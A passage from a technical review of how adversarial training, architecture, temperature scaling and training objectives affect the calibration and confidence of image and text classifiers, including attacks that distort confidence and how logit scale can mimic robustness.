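| PreActResNet-18, Rebuffi and colleagues | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Dai and colleagues | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Carmon and colleagues | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

In both groups, the network with the new component has a higher AUROC than the other robust network in every column. Rescaling with a single temperature usually changes AUROC very little, so these differences are probably more than a shift in confidence. But Grabinski and colleagues did not compare calibration errors after rescaling. On clean images, the ordinary networks still have the highest AUROCs.

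The two robust PreActResNets differ in more than pooling. The low-cut network was trained with single-step attacks and no extra data, while Rebuffi and colleagues used extra data. Their network is 56.66% accurate under AutoAttack, against 36.69% for the low-cut network in the pooling paper, though clean accuracy is similar (83.53% and 84.81%). If adversarial training tends to lower AUROC on clean images, the low-cut network may have lost less AUROC because it gained less robustness, regardless of its pooling.

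The attack used in training could also explain their observation that the low-cut network has consistently high confidence when it is right, while the confidence of Rebuffi and colleagues' network varies widely. Adversarial training probably fits confidence to the attacked images. Single-step attacks fool the network less often than PGD does, so a network trained on them is right more often during training and may learn to be more confident.

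Grabinski and colleagues trained ten networks with low-cut pooling from different random starts. All ten had high confidence in correct predictions and lower confidence in errors, with little variation between them, so the pattern is not due to one lucky run. But without ten matching networks that use standard pooling, it's unclear how much of the pattern comes from the pooling layer.

They also compared several kinds of pooling combined with adversarial training. Low-cut pooling had the highest AUROC under both attacks, but its AUROC on clean images was similar to the baseline's. If these networks were trained with FGSM, as in the pooling paper, most of those without low-cut pooling probably suffered catastrophic overfitting. Their low AUROCs under attack would then be another symptom of their lack of robustness.

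The evidence on activation functions comes from one network. The training data also differ, because Carmon and colleagues added real photographs and Dai and colleagues added synthetic images. The difference in clean AUROC is only 0.012. With 10,000 test images, each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.004, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain the difference, but the random initialization or the training data might.

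Grabinski and colleagues call this "an arguably sparse basis" for conclusions. They also write that only one RobustBench model uses an activation function other than ReLU. But Gowal and colleagues, who trained several of the RobustBench networks, had already adopted SiLU. Those networks could provide more evidence about smooth activation functions, though they too differ from the others in size and training.

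On pictures with noise, blur and similar corruptions, the advantage of both components nearly disappears. Grabinski and colleagues describe their effect there as marginal.

### Attacks that stop early

The robust networks have higher AUROCs under attack than on clean images. This is odd because an attack should make errors harder to recognise, by lowering confidence in correct predictions and raising confidence in wrong ones.

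The way the attack ends may explain this. Grabinski and colleagues describe Squares as changing a picture until the label flips. If the attack then stops, the network has only just switched to the wrong class, so its confidence in that class is low. Some evaluations also return the original picture when an attack fails, so the predictions that stay correct keep their original confidence.

A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class's lead over the other, in logits, is normally distributed with 85% of leads above zero. An attack can lower every lead by the same amount, enough to leave 55% above zero. The AUROC then depends heavily on how the attack ends:

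| Procedure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.81 |
| Full attack on every picture | 0.54 |
| Attack stops once the prediction is wrong | 0.89 |
| Same, and pictures that survive return to their original state | 0.99 |

The network is the same in every row, so the stopping rule may explain much of why the AUROCs for Squares are so high, between 0.97 and 0.99. Both robust networks in a pair face the same attack, so the rule doesn't automatically favour one of them, but it makes a real difference between them hard to detect.

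It is less clear whether this applies to PGD, because Grabinski and colleagues describe the stopping rule only for Squares. The robust networks' AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 are hard to explain if every picture received the full attack. But the ordinary PreActResNet's AUROC of 0.094 means that its few correct predictions had lower confidence than almost all of its errors, which would be unlikely if surviving pictures had returned to their original state. An early stop alone could still be compatible with that AUROC, because one PGD step can move a picture far past an ordinary network's decision boundary. Running PGD for a fixed number of steps on every picture, and always keeping the final picture, would settle the question.

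### Model families in ordinary training

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that depth and width affect calibration, which led many researchers to expect larger and more accurate networks to be worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested that expectation on 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). The families included BiT, which consists of ResNets, and two that don't rely on convolutions: vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them.

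They fitted each network's temperature on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured ECE on the other 40,000, before and after rescaling. Before rescaling, the calibration of ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT networks overlapped. Afterwards, the families were easier to tell apart, and ViT networks were better calibrated than BiT networks of the same accuracy. The difference between these families is therefore more than a shift in confidence, which rescaling would have removed.

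Larger networks within a family usually had a slightly higher ECE after rescaling, but they were also more accurate. Minderer and colleagues therefore compared families on both measures and found that changing the size of a BiT network could not give it the combination of accuracy and calibration that ViT networks had. The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the difference either. When they increased it from 1.3 million to 300 million images, the rescaled ECE of a small BiT network stayed at 0.0185.

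Comparing ECE between networks of different accuracy can also be misleading, because chance variation within bins inflates ECE and tends to inflate it less for more accurate networks. For BiT networks after rescaling, higher accuracy went with higher or lower ECE depending on the number of bins. As a check, Minderer and colleagues predicted each network's log loss and Brier score from its accuracy and compared the residuals. They found largely the same relationships between network families.

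They conclude that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, but they infer this by elimination because the families also differ in their training recipes. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), by Tao and colleagues, is better suited to isolating the effect of architecture because it uses NATS-Bench, a collection of small networks that share a training recipe and differ in how their layers connect or how wide they are. The study reports 117,702 networks, apparently 39,234 architectures on each of three datasets, and also includes 11 vision transformers.

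Even a real difference in calibration may matter less than a difference in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can either accept a prediction or abstain for a fixed penalty. One large ViT had an ECE 0.007 higher than a smaller one, but its error rate was 7.6 percentage points lower, and it gave a lower total penalty at every penalty setting and abstention rate they tested.

### Newer backbones

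Later comparisons cast doubt on the claim that transformers are better calibrated. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, is better calibrated than a vision transformer when both are trained on labelled images. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, also use ConvNeXt to challenge the view that self-attention gives transformers better uncertainty estimates. Minderer and colleagues compared transformers mainly with older convolutional designs, so their result may not extend to convolutional networks in general.

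*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) gives calibration errors before and after rescaling for two ResNets, a DenseNet and two vision transformers. Rescaling narrows the differences between these five networks but does not remove them:

| Dataset | Range of errors before rescaling | After one temperature each |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.44 to 1.97 | 1.29 to 1.51 |
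| CIFAR-100 | 7.60 to 10.79 | 4.22 to 6.89 |
| ImageNet | 2.01 to 5.77 | 1.51 to 3.28 |

The calibration error that remains after correction depends partly on how flexible the correction is. On CIFAR-100, the larger vision transformer has the highest error after scaling with a single temperature, 6.89. With the paper's own adaptive method, its error falls to 2.26, the second lowest of the five. A difference that remains after single-temperature scaling is therefore more than a shift in overall confidence, but it may still be easy to correct after training.

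Some recent networks are under-confident even without adversarial training. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 that classify brain scans both had accuracy somewhat above their confidence. A temperature of about 0.62 reduced the transformer's ECE from 0.066 to 0.020 and the ResNet's from 0.072 to 0.016. The two architectures are very different but needed nearly the same correction, which suggests the under-confidence came from something they shared, such as the training recipe or the data.

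*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar temperatures, from 0.58 to 0.68, for convolutional networks and transformers on brain scans. All were trained with label smoothing and were under-confident. In Minderer and colleagues' study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was also the only family trained with label smoothing and the only one that was strongly under-confident. Rescaling the brain-scan networks lowered ECE in eight of nine runs, but log loss and Brier score on the test images stayed the same or got slightly worse, so the lower ECE is weak evidence that the probabilities became more useful.

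### Larger networks and transformers with adversarial training

The evidence on size is thinner for robust networks. Among the ImageNet models that Grabinski and colleagues tested are three from Salman and colleagues. Under both PGD and Squares, the largest was the best at picking out correct predictions by confidence, and the smallest was the worst:

| Network (Salman and colleagues) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
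|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.50% | 31.92% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.87% | 42.23% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.41% | 44.75% |

Grabinski and colleagues suggest that larger networks may separate the confidences of correct and wrong predictions better. However, they based this comparison on precision-recall curves, which depend on accuracy. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the share of correct predictions above any threshold would equal the accuracy, so the largest network would have a precision of about 0.45 under PGD and the smallest about 0.32. The largest network could therefore have the best curve even if its confidence separated correct from wrong predictions no better than the other networks' did.

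Even this kind of comparison is hard to find for robustly trained transformers. Croce and colleagues rescaled only residual networks, and the average Hesse and colleagues report for 11 pairs of ImageNet models cannot show whether transformers respond differently from convolutional networks. The advantage Minderer and colleagues found for transformers may not hold after adversarial training, which changes both accuracy and the images that determine a network's confidence. Testing this would require comparing a transformer and a convolutional network with the same adversarial training and similar clean accuracy, after fitting a separate temperature to each.

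## What happens to confidence under attack and on shifted data?

A temperature fitted on clean images leaves a robust network over-confident under attack, because its accuracy usually falls much further than its confidence. Noise and blur have a similar effect. Some attacks also work poorly when the scale of the logits makes a network's confidence extremely high or low, so a mere shift in confidence can be mistaken for robustness.

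### One network with two accuracies

On RobustBench, the normalised network is right on roughly 85% of clean pictures and 54% of attacked ones. Its average confidence would have to fall by about 31 points under attack for it to be calibrated in both conditions.

To see how far confidence might fall on its own, take again two classes with normally distributed leads, 85% of them above zero, and an attack that lowers every lead equally, this time leaving 54% above zero. One temperature then calibrates the network perfectly on clean pictures, and another, about ten times as high, calibrates it perfectly on attacked ones:

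| Temperature fitted on | Clean accuracy | Clean confidence | Accuracy under attack | Confidence under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Attacked pictures | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

No single temperature calibrates the network on both clean and attacked pictures. With the first temperature, confidence falls by only 7 points under attack, so the network is over-confident by 24 points. With the second, it is under-confident by 29 points on clean pictures.

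Without rescaling, a typical robust network lies somewhere between these two rows. Croce and colleagues found an average ECE of 21% on clean pictures, mostly from under-confidence. A network with 85% accuracy and confidence 21 points lower has an average confidence of 64%. If this fell by 7 points under attack, it would be 57%, only 3 points above the robust accuracy. Low confidence may therefore match accuracy much better on attacked pictures than on clean ones, as expected if adversarial training fits confidence to attacked pictures. Fitting a temperature on clean pictures would then improve calibration on those pictures and worsen it under attack.

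Few studies measure confidence under attack or on shifted data, and their results are mixed. Grabinski and colleagues report that, on average, PGD attacks lower the ECE of robust networks on CIFAR-100 but raise it on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 figures are doubtful.

### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Corrupted pictures raise the same problem without an attacker. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the usual test pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* reports that one network's ECE at the first severity level of CIFAR-100-C is 11.17% on brightened pictures and 25.36% on pictures with Gaussian noise. Using a single temperature for all pictures lowers these errors by about 11% each, to 9.93% and 22.50%, so the network remains far worse calibrated on the noisy pictures.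 The paper's method, which adapts the correction to each picture, lowers them to 2.33% and 6.09%.

Adversarial training can help here, and some of the benefit survives rescaling. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* compares ResNet-18 networks trained with and without attacks. The attacks were much weaker than usual, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | ECE on corrupted pictures |
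|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |

After temperature scaling, the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 11.3% for the ordinary network and 6.7% for the ℓ∞ network, so the difference is more than a shift in confidence. But on clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised the ECE slightly.

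Much of the improvement seems to come from higher accuracy. If both networks are over-confident in nearly every bin, their average confidence on corrupted pictures is accuracy plus ECE, or about 91% for the ordinary network and 94% for the ℓ∞ network. In that case, adversarial training narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making the network right more often, even though its confidence also rose. Before rescaling, the ECE is a similar share of the error rate for both networks, at 65% for the ordinary network and 62% for the ℓ∞ network. The ImageNet-100 results fit this reading, since accuracy on corrupted pictures hardly changed and the ECE improved slightly with ℓ2 training and got worse with ℓ∞ training.

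Results with larger budgets are better evidence that lower confidence also helps. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell back to 73.8%, about the same as with ordinary training. But the ECE tended to fall as the budget grew, both before and after rescaling, so accuracy can't explain an improvement at the largest budgets.

### Attacks that leave the predicted class alone

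An attacker can also ruin a network's confidence without changing a single prediction. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, propose an attack that makes a network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. It works as follows:

1. The attacker computes how each colour value affects the network's confidence in its predicted class.
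2. If the prediction is correct, the attacker changes the picture slightly in the direction that lowers this confidence. If it is wrong, the attacker does the opposite.
3. If the predicted class changes, the attacker tries again with a smaller change, and gives up after a fixed number of attempts.

The attacker needs to know the true labels but not the network's weights. A second version of the attack computes the direction from an ensemble of other networks and needs only predicted classes from the target network.

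Someone who monitors only accuracy would miss the attack, because accuracy stays the same. Average confidence may not reveal it either. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.85, with an average confidence of 0.90 when it is right and 0.57 when it is wrong. An attack that changes these two confidences to 0.83 and 0.96 leaves the overall average at 0.85, but the network is now more confident in its errors than in its correct predictions. Temperature scaling can't repair this, because the attack has damaged the ranking of predictions by confidence.

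Galil and El-Yaniv tested ordinary ImageNet networks. Under their strongest attack, about 20% of an EfficientNet's most confident predictions were wrong. Averaging predictions may improve how well confidence ranks them on clean images, but the attack also succeeded against deep ensembles and against Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several runs of one network with random parts switched off.

Some attacks lower a model's ECE. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies language models that state their confidence in words or numbers. The attacks raised GPT-4's ECE in most cases, but Llama-3-70B started out more over-confident, so an attack that lowered its confidence could appear to improve its calibration.

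A guarantee that holds for every attack within a budget is a stronger form of protection. Existing certification methods can prove that a prediction won't change, but the confidence may still move. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, derive bounds on how bad calibration can become. They give a formula for the Brier score, to which each picture contributes separately. The worst case for each picture is the lowest possible confidence if the prediction is right and the highest if it is wrong. ECE is harder to bound because a change in confidence can move a picture into another bin, where its error may cancel another picture's. They approximate the worst case for ECE with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

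### Do robust networks resist these attacks?

Adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move a network's output, so it should also protect confidence. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues tested this in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), using 23 RobustBench models, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. They ran 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 images from each dataset, once to raise confidence as far as possible and once to lower it. The ℓ∞ budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

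They measured a signed version of the ECE that omits the absolute value, so that errors in different bins can cancel. It is close to accuracy minus average confidence, and a positive value means under-confidence. Averaging their results by type of network gives:

| Networks | No attack | Attack that raises confidence | Attack that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all 15 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
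| ImageNet, four ResNets | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet, two Swin and two ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

In the first column, all but one of the CIFAR-10 models are under-confident on clean images, by an average close to the 21% that Croce and colleagues found in an earlier collection. The Swin transformers and ConvNeXts are also clearly under-confident, so the problem is not confined to ResNets or small images.

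In the second column, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models became over-confident. Ledda and colleagues attribute this resistance to the models' natural under-confidence, and to that extent it reflects a shift in confidence rather than better calibration. A network whose confidence starts 19 points too low can rise by 10 and still be under-confident. If temperature scaling had first corrected the shortfall, the same attack would have left the network over-confident. A temperature below 1 also magnifies every change the attacker makes to the logits, and T = 0.5 doubles them.

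The same objection applies to their main measure, the uncertainty span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that attacks can produce on each picture, averaged over all pictures. Low confidence can make the span small without any robustness. A ten-class network with a normalised last layer, evenly spread class weights and no scale factor has an entropy between 2.21 and 2.30 on every possible input. Its span could never exceed 0.10, smaller than that of any of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, even if an attacker could change every prediction. Among those models, a ResNet-18 has the second-smallest span, 0.34, although it ranks only thirteenth in robust accuracy and is the most under-confident, by 39 points. The smallest span, 0.15, belongs to a network known to hinder gradient-based attacks, and Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable.

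Ledda and colleagues ran a more convincing test, which ranks pictures by entropy. They mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with pictures from ten unfamiliar classes and used entropy to tell them apart. The attacker altered only the unfamiliar pictures, to make the network more certain about them. The AUROC here is the chance that an unfamiliar picture has higher entropy than a familiar one. For five of the six WideResNets they tested, it fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68, so these networks kept some ability to recognise unfamiliar pictures. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the attack reversed the ranking. The tables include no undefended network, but in earlier work Ledda and colleagues found that even small alterations could make predictions on unfamiliar pictures more certain than those on any familiar one.

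They also offer a theoretical argument for why adversarial training causes under-confidence. Take pictures that belong to class A with probability q and otherwise to class B, and let r be the probability that the network gives to class A. If an attacker can always lower the probability of the true class by b, the average loss is

−q log(r − b) − (1 − q) log(1 − r − b)

which is lowest at

r = q − b(2q − 1).

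With q = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the network's best output on the clean picture is 0.74. Without an attacker, b is zero and the best output is 0.9. The ranking of pictures by confidence stays the same, but one temperature can't fully undo the effect, because the temperature needed is 0.59 at q = 0.6, 0.48 at q = 0.9 and 0.29 at q = 0.99. The argument covers only two classes and treats b as fixed, whereas real training also reduces what the attacker can do.

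### How a shift in confidence can look like robustness

A PGD attacker usually follows the gradient of the log loss. For a picture of class y, this is

−Σ pₖ ∇(z_y − zₖ)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the picture. Each wrong class pulls the attack towards itself with a strength equal to its probability pₖ. Dividing the logits by a temperature changes these probabilities, even though it changes no prediction and creates no real robustness.

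If confidence is extremely high, all the wrong-class probabilities pₖ are close to zero, so the gradient is small. An ℓ∞ attack can still use a small gradient, because it needs only the sign of each component. But if the true class's logit leads by 200, a wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient no longer gives the attacker a direction to follow.

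In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images against a published CIFAR-10 defence, after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every component of the gradient was zero and the attack failed. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack much more effective.

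For this reason, AutoAttack includes a loss that the scale of the logits cannot affect. Croce and Hein call it the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max zₖ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5, and multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged. The loss becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image. The numerator alone would also avoid the softmax, but it depends on the scale of the logits. On individual models, it did up to 21% worse than the full ratio and never more than 5% better.

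### A text classifier that only seemed robust

Attacks on text can fail for the same reason. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, took an ordinary classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative and sharpened its confidence with a very low temperature. Average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%, and clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%. They then ran four standard attacks, three that replace words and one, DeepWordBug, that alters characters:

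| Attack | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, sharpened | Accuracy, sharpened and recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| Textfooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

Sharpening seemed to triple the classifier's robustness to Textfooler, but recalibration removed the entire gain. For the last column, Raina and colleagues fitted a temperature to a copy of the classifier, searched for adversarial texts on that copy, and used them against the sharpened original. This works because the copy and the original predict the same class for every text.

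Textfooler and PWWS begin by ranking the words in a review by how much each one affects the output. Suppose the predicted class leads by 8 logits, and removing one word lowers the lead to 7 while removing another lowers it to 6. The confidences are 0.9997, 0.9991 and 0.9975, so the attacker can tell which word matters more. Sharpening the classifier with a temperature of 0.1 raises the leads to 80, 70 and 60, and the computer stores all three confidences as exactly 1. Raina and colleagues compared the word rankings from the original and sharpened classifiers and found an average correlation of only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for Textfooler.

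Extremely low confidence can have the same effect. Flattening the film-review classifier's average confidence to 50.00007% raised its accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.11% to 32.18%. On news articles with four possible topics, flattening raised accuracy under Textfooler from 31.63% to 59.17%. Recalibrating the film-review classifier did not help, but only because the fit failed and left average confidence at 50.00004%. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug to 21.98%.

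This can happen even when nobody sharpens a classifier on purpose. Raina and colleagues found that a common form of adversarial training for text made classifiers almost certain of every prediction when it also rescaled each training update to a fixed length. Accuracy under the Textfooler attack was 58.02%, but it fell to 17.73% after recalibration, about the same as for the undefended classifier.

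Changing the temperature during training, unlike changing it afterwards, affects what the classifier learns. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under Textfooler rose from 18.79% to 26.83% even after recalibration, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

Defences against privacy attacks have a similar weakness. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) concerns model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a network's training images. Using a temperature to raise an undefended network's confidence cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 56% without changing any predicted class. Lowering the confidence of three defended networks raised the success rate from 29% to 84%. Much of the protection had therefore come from high confidence, which anyone with access to the logits could rescale.

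### How robust is the normalised network?

Hypersphere embedding, Pang and colleagues' normalised last layer, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from 53.97% to 59.36%. Part of this gain arose because the attack used the cosines without the scale s.

With ten classes and raw cosines, the gradient of the log loss is still nonzero, but it is spread across too many wrong classes. Suppose the true class has a cosine of 0.6, the runner-up 0.3, and the other eight about −0.11 each. The runner-up is the attacker's easiest target, yet it gets only 16% of the wrong classes' total weight in the gradient, little more than the 11% it would get if all nine counted equally. When the cosines are scaled by s = 15, it gets 98%.

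Pang and colleagues checked for this problem by putting the training scale and margin back into the attacker's loss. Accuracy fell from 59.36% to 55.25% under 20-step PGD, and from 57.59% to 52.54% under 500-step PGD. The ordinary network scores 53.97% and 51.63% on these tests, so the gain over it shrank from between five and six points to about one. The scale probably accounts for most of the drop, because the margin does not change the wrong classes' relative influence on the attack.

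Other attacks also reduce the gain, and the fairest comparison uses the lowest score that Pang and colleagues found for each network. They also combined hypersphere embedding with adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between a network's logits on clean and attacked pictures, and with TRADES:

| Training | 20-step PGD, without | 20-step PGD, with | Lowest score, without | Lowest score, with |
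|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 53.97% | 59.36% | 51.23% | 52.54% |
| Logit pairing | 52.29% | 57.69% | 49.55% | 48.64% |
| TRADES | 56.48% | 62.02% | 53.58% | 53.50% |

Normalisation seems to add more than five points in every row under 20-step PGD. Measured by the lowest scores, it adds 1.3 points in the first row and nothing in the other two. Only the first row includes the adapted attack, so the normalised networks in the other two rows may be weaker than they appear.

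The effect looks similarly small under AutoAttack. A normalised WideResNet of the size in these tests has 53.16% accuracy, and the deeper one on RobustBench has 53.74%. The network most similar to the deeper one but with an ordinary last layer, by Rice and colleagues, has 53.42%. The deeper normalised network therefore gets 32 more of the 10,000 test images right, which may have nothing to do with the last layer because the training recipes also differ.

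## Do changes to the training objective calibrate robust networks better?

A new training objective can improve how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors, which temperature scaling can hardly do. Few papers report the ECE of robust networks, and almost none fit a temperature to every network they compare, so it is mostly unknown whether a new objective also improves calibration. But the better studies keep the architecture fixed and vary only the loss, so they isolate the cause of a change more cleanly than most studies of architecture do.

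### Low confidence on attacked pictures

Standard adversarial training rewards full confidence in the true class of every attacked picture. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, reward almost none. If δ is the alteration, ε the budget and K the number of classes, their target for an attacked picture is

λ × (true label) + (1 − λ) / K, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)¹⁰

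where the true label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, an alteration of a tenth of the budget lowers the true class's target to 0.41, and half the budget lowers it to 0.10, the level of a guess. The other half of each training batch consists of clean pictures with ordinary labels, which keeps confidence high on those.

At test time, the network rejects any picture whose confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of the correctly classified clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, these are the error rates among the pictures that pass:

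| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 0.03 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.06 | ℓ2 attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, half clean pictures | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

Both networks were trained only on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03. The method does slightly worse than adversarial training against those attacks, but much better against ℓ2 attacks. It is also far more accurate on clean inputs. Stutz and colleagues explain the higher accuracy with an example of two inputs from different classes that lie exactly one budget apart. Adversarial training rewards full confidence in both classes at the same point, so the network misclassifies the input from the rarer class. The softer target lets it classify both correctly.

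The gain against ℓ2 attacks is more than a shift in confidence, because the threshold depends on each network's own correct predictions. Lowering every confidence would lower the threshold too and leave the rejections roughly the same. But rejected pictures don't count as errors here, even if the network would have classified them correctly. An attacker can easily get a picture rejected, because the network has learned to lose confidence after a tiny alteration.

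Lowering this network's confidence on attacked pictures does not seem to reduce its confidence on clean ones much. On SVHN, 99% of its correct predictions on clean pictures met the confidence threshold of about 0.6. Its calibration on clean pictures is still unimpressive. Qin and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.37% on CIFAR-10 and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, both well above the ECE of an ordinary network after temperature scaling.

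### Smoothing labels according to vulnerability

Qin and colleagues looked for the images that cause most of the calibration error in ordinary networks. For each test image, they found the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the prediction, then divided the images into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest to attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for easily attacked images and close to zero for the most robust ones, although the most easily attacked ImageNet group was fairly well calibrated.

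Their training method gives each group its own amount of label smoothing. After each pass through the training data, it updates the target t for the true class in a group by

t ← t − a × (confidence − accuracy)

where a is a step size, and confidence and accuracy come from validation pictures that are about equally easy to attack. The method keeps t between 1/K and 1 and divides the remaining probability equally among all the other classes. It gave these ECEs:

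| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% | 18.2% |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% | 14.0% |
| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% | 16.3% |
| Smoothing by vulnerability | 0.64% | 2.27% | 13.2% |

The margin over temperature scaling is small on CIFAR-10 and larger on CIFAR-100, where the fitted temperature may have been poor. The results in the last row also required attacking the training images throughout training. A version that needs less computation, ranking the images once with an ordinary network, had an ECE of 14.2% on corrupted images, slightly worse than temperature scaling.

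Plain label smoothing may mostly shift confidence. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.90 for a picture whose class is 99% certain, and at 0.55 for one whose class is 60% certain. The first picture still gets the higher confidence. Undoing the effect would take a temperature of 0.65 for the first picture and 0.92 for the second, so a single temperature can remove much of the effect but not all of it.

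Smoothing by vulnerability can change the order of pictures by confidence, because two pictures that a network classifies with equal confidence may belong to different groups. There is some evidence that it does. When Qin and colleagues used entropy to distinguish CIFAR-10 pictures from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 ones, AUROC was 0.885 with their method and 0.832 with plain smoothing. But they did not fit a temperature to the smoothed networks, so it's unclear how much of their method's advantage in ECE would remain after doing so.

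The method would probably do nothing for a typical robust network on clean images. When confidence is below accuracy, the update raises the target for the true class, but that target already starts at its maximum of 1. The network would therefore keep training on ordinary labels and stay under-confident.

### Softer targets in adversarial training

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed labels of adversarial training with targets from the network itself. They keep a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the first one's. If P is the copy's softmax output for the clean picture at a temperature τ, the target for the attacked picture is

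w × P + (1 − w) × (true label).

On CIFAR-10, w rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training, as the copy becomes more reliable, and τ falls from 2.5 to 2. If the copy gives a wrong class the highest probability, w falls by the difference between that probability and the true class's. Suppose w is 0.95 and the copy gives a picture of a cat 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". Then w falls to 0.85, and the target is 0.49 for "cat" and 0.43 for "dog". The true class always has the highest probability in the target, but the target still reflects the picture's resemblance to a dog.

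With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training on softer targets raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38% and barely changed clean accuracy. The gain was larger at the end of training, from 43.19% to 47.18%, because the softer targets reduced overfitting to the adversarial training images.

Wu and colleagues describe the resulting targets as well calibrated, but their evidence is a set of entropy histograms showing that robust networks are less certain than ordinary ones about misclassified and unfamiliar images. A network that was less certain about everything would produce similar histograms. They base their claim that robust networks are better calibrated partly on Grabinski and colleagues, whose reported ECE for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks cannot be right.

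The method may even make under-confidence worse. Suppose the copy has a confidence of 0.69 in a correct prediction and divides the rest equally among nine classes. At τ = 2, its confidence falls to 0.33, and with w = 0.95 the target for the true class is 0.37. If the network matches this target, the copy's next output and the next target will be less confident too. Repeating the calculation brings the confidence down to about 0.18. Real networks should stay above this level, because they won't match their targets exactly and are more confident on the clean pictures that the copy sees than on the attacked ones. Still, the calculation suggests that anyone using the method should fit a temperature afterwards.

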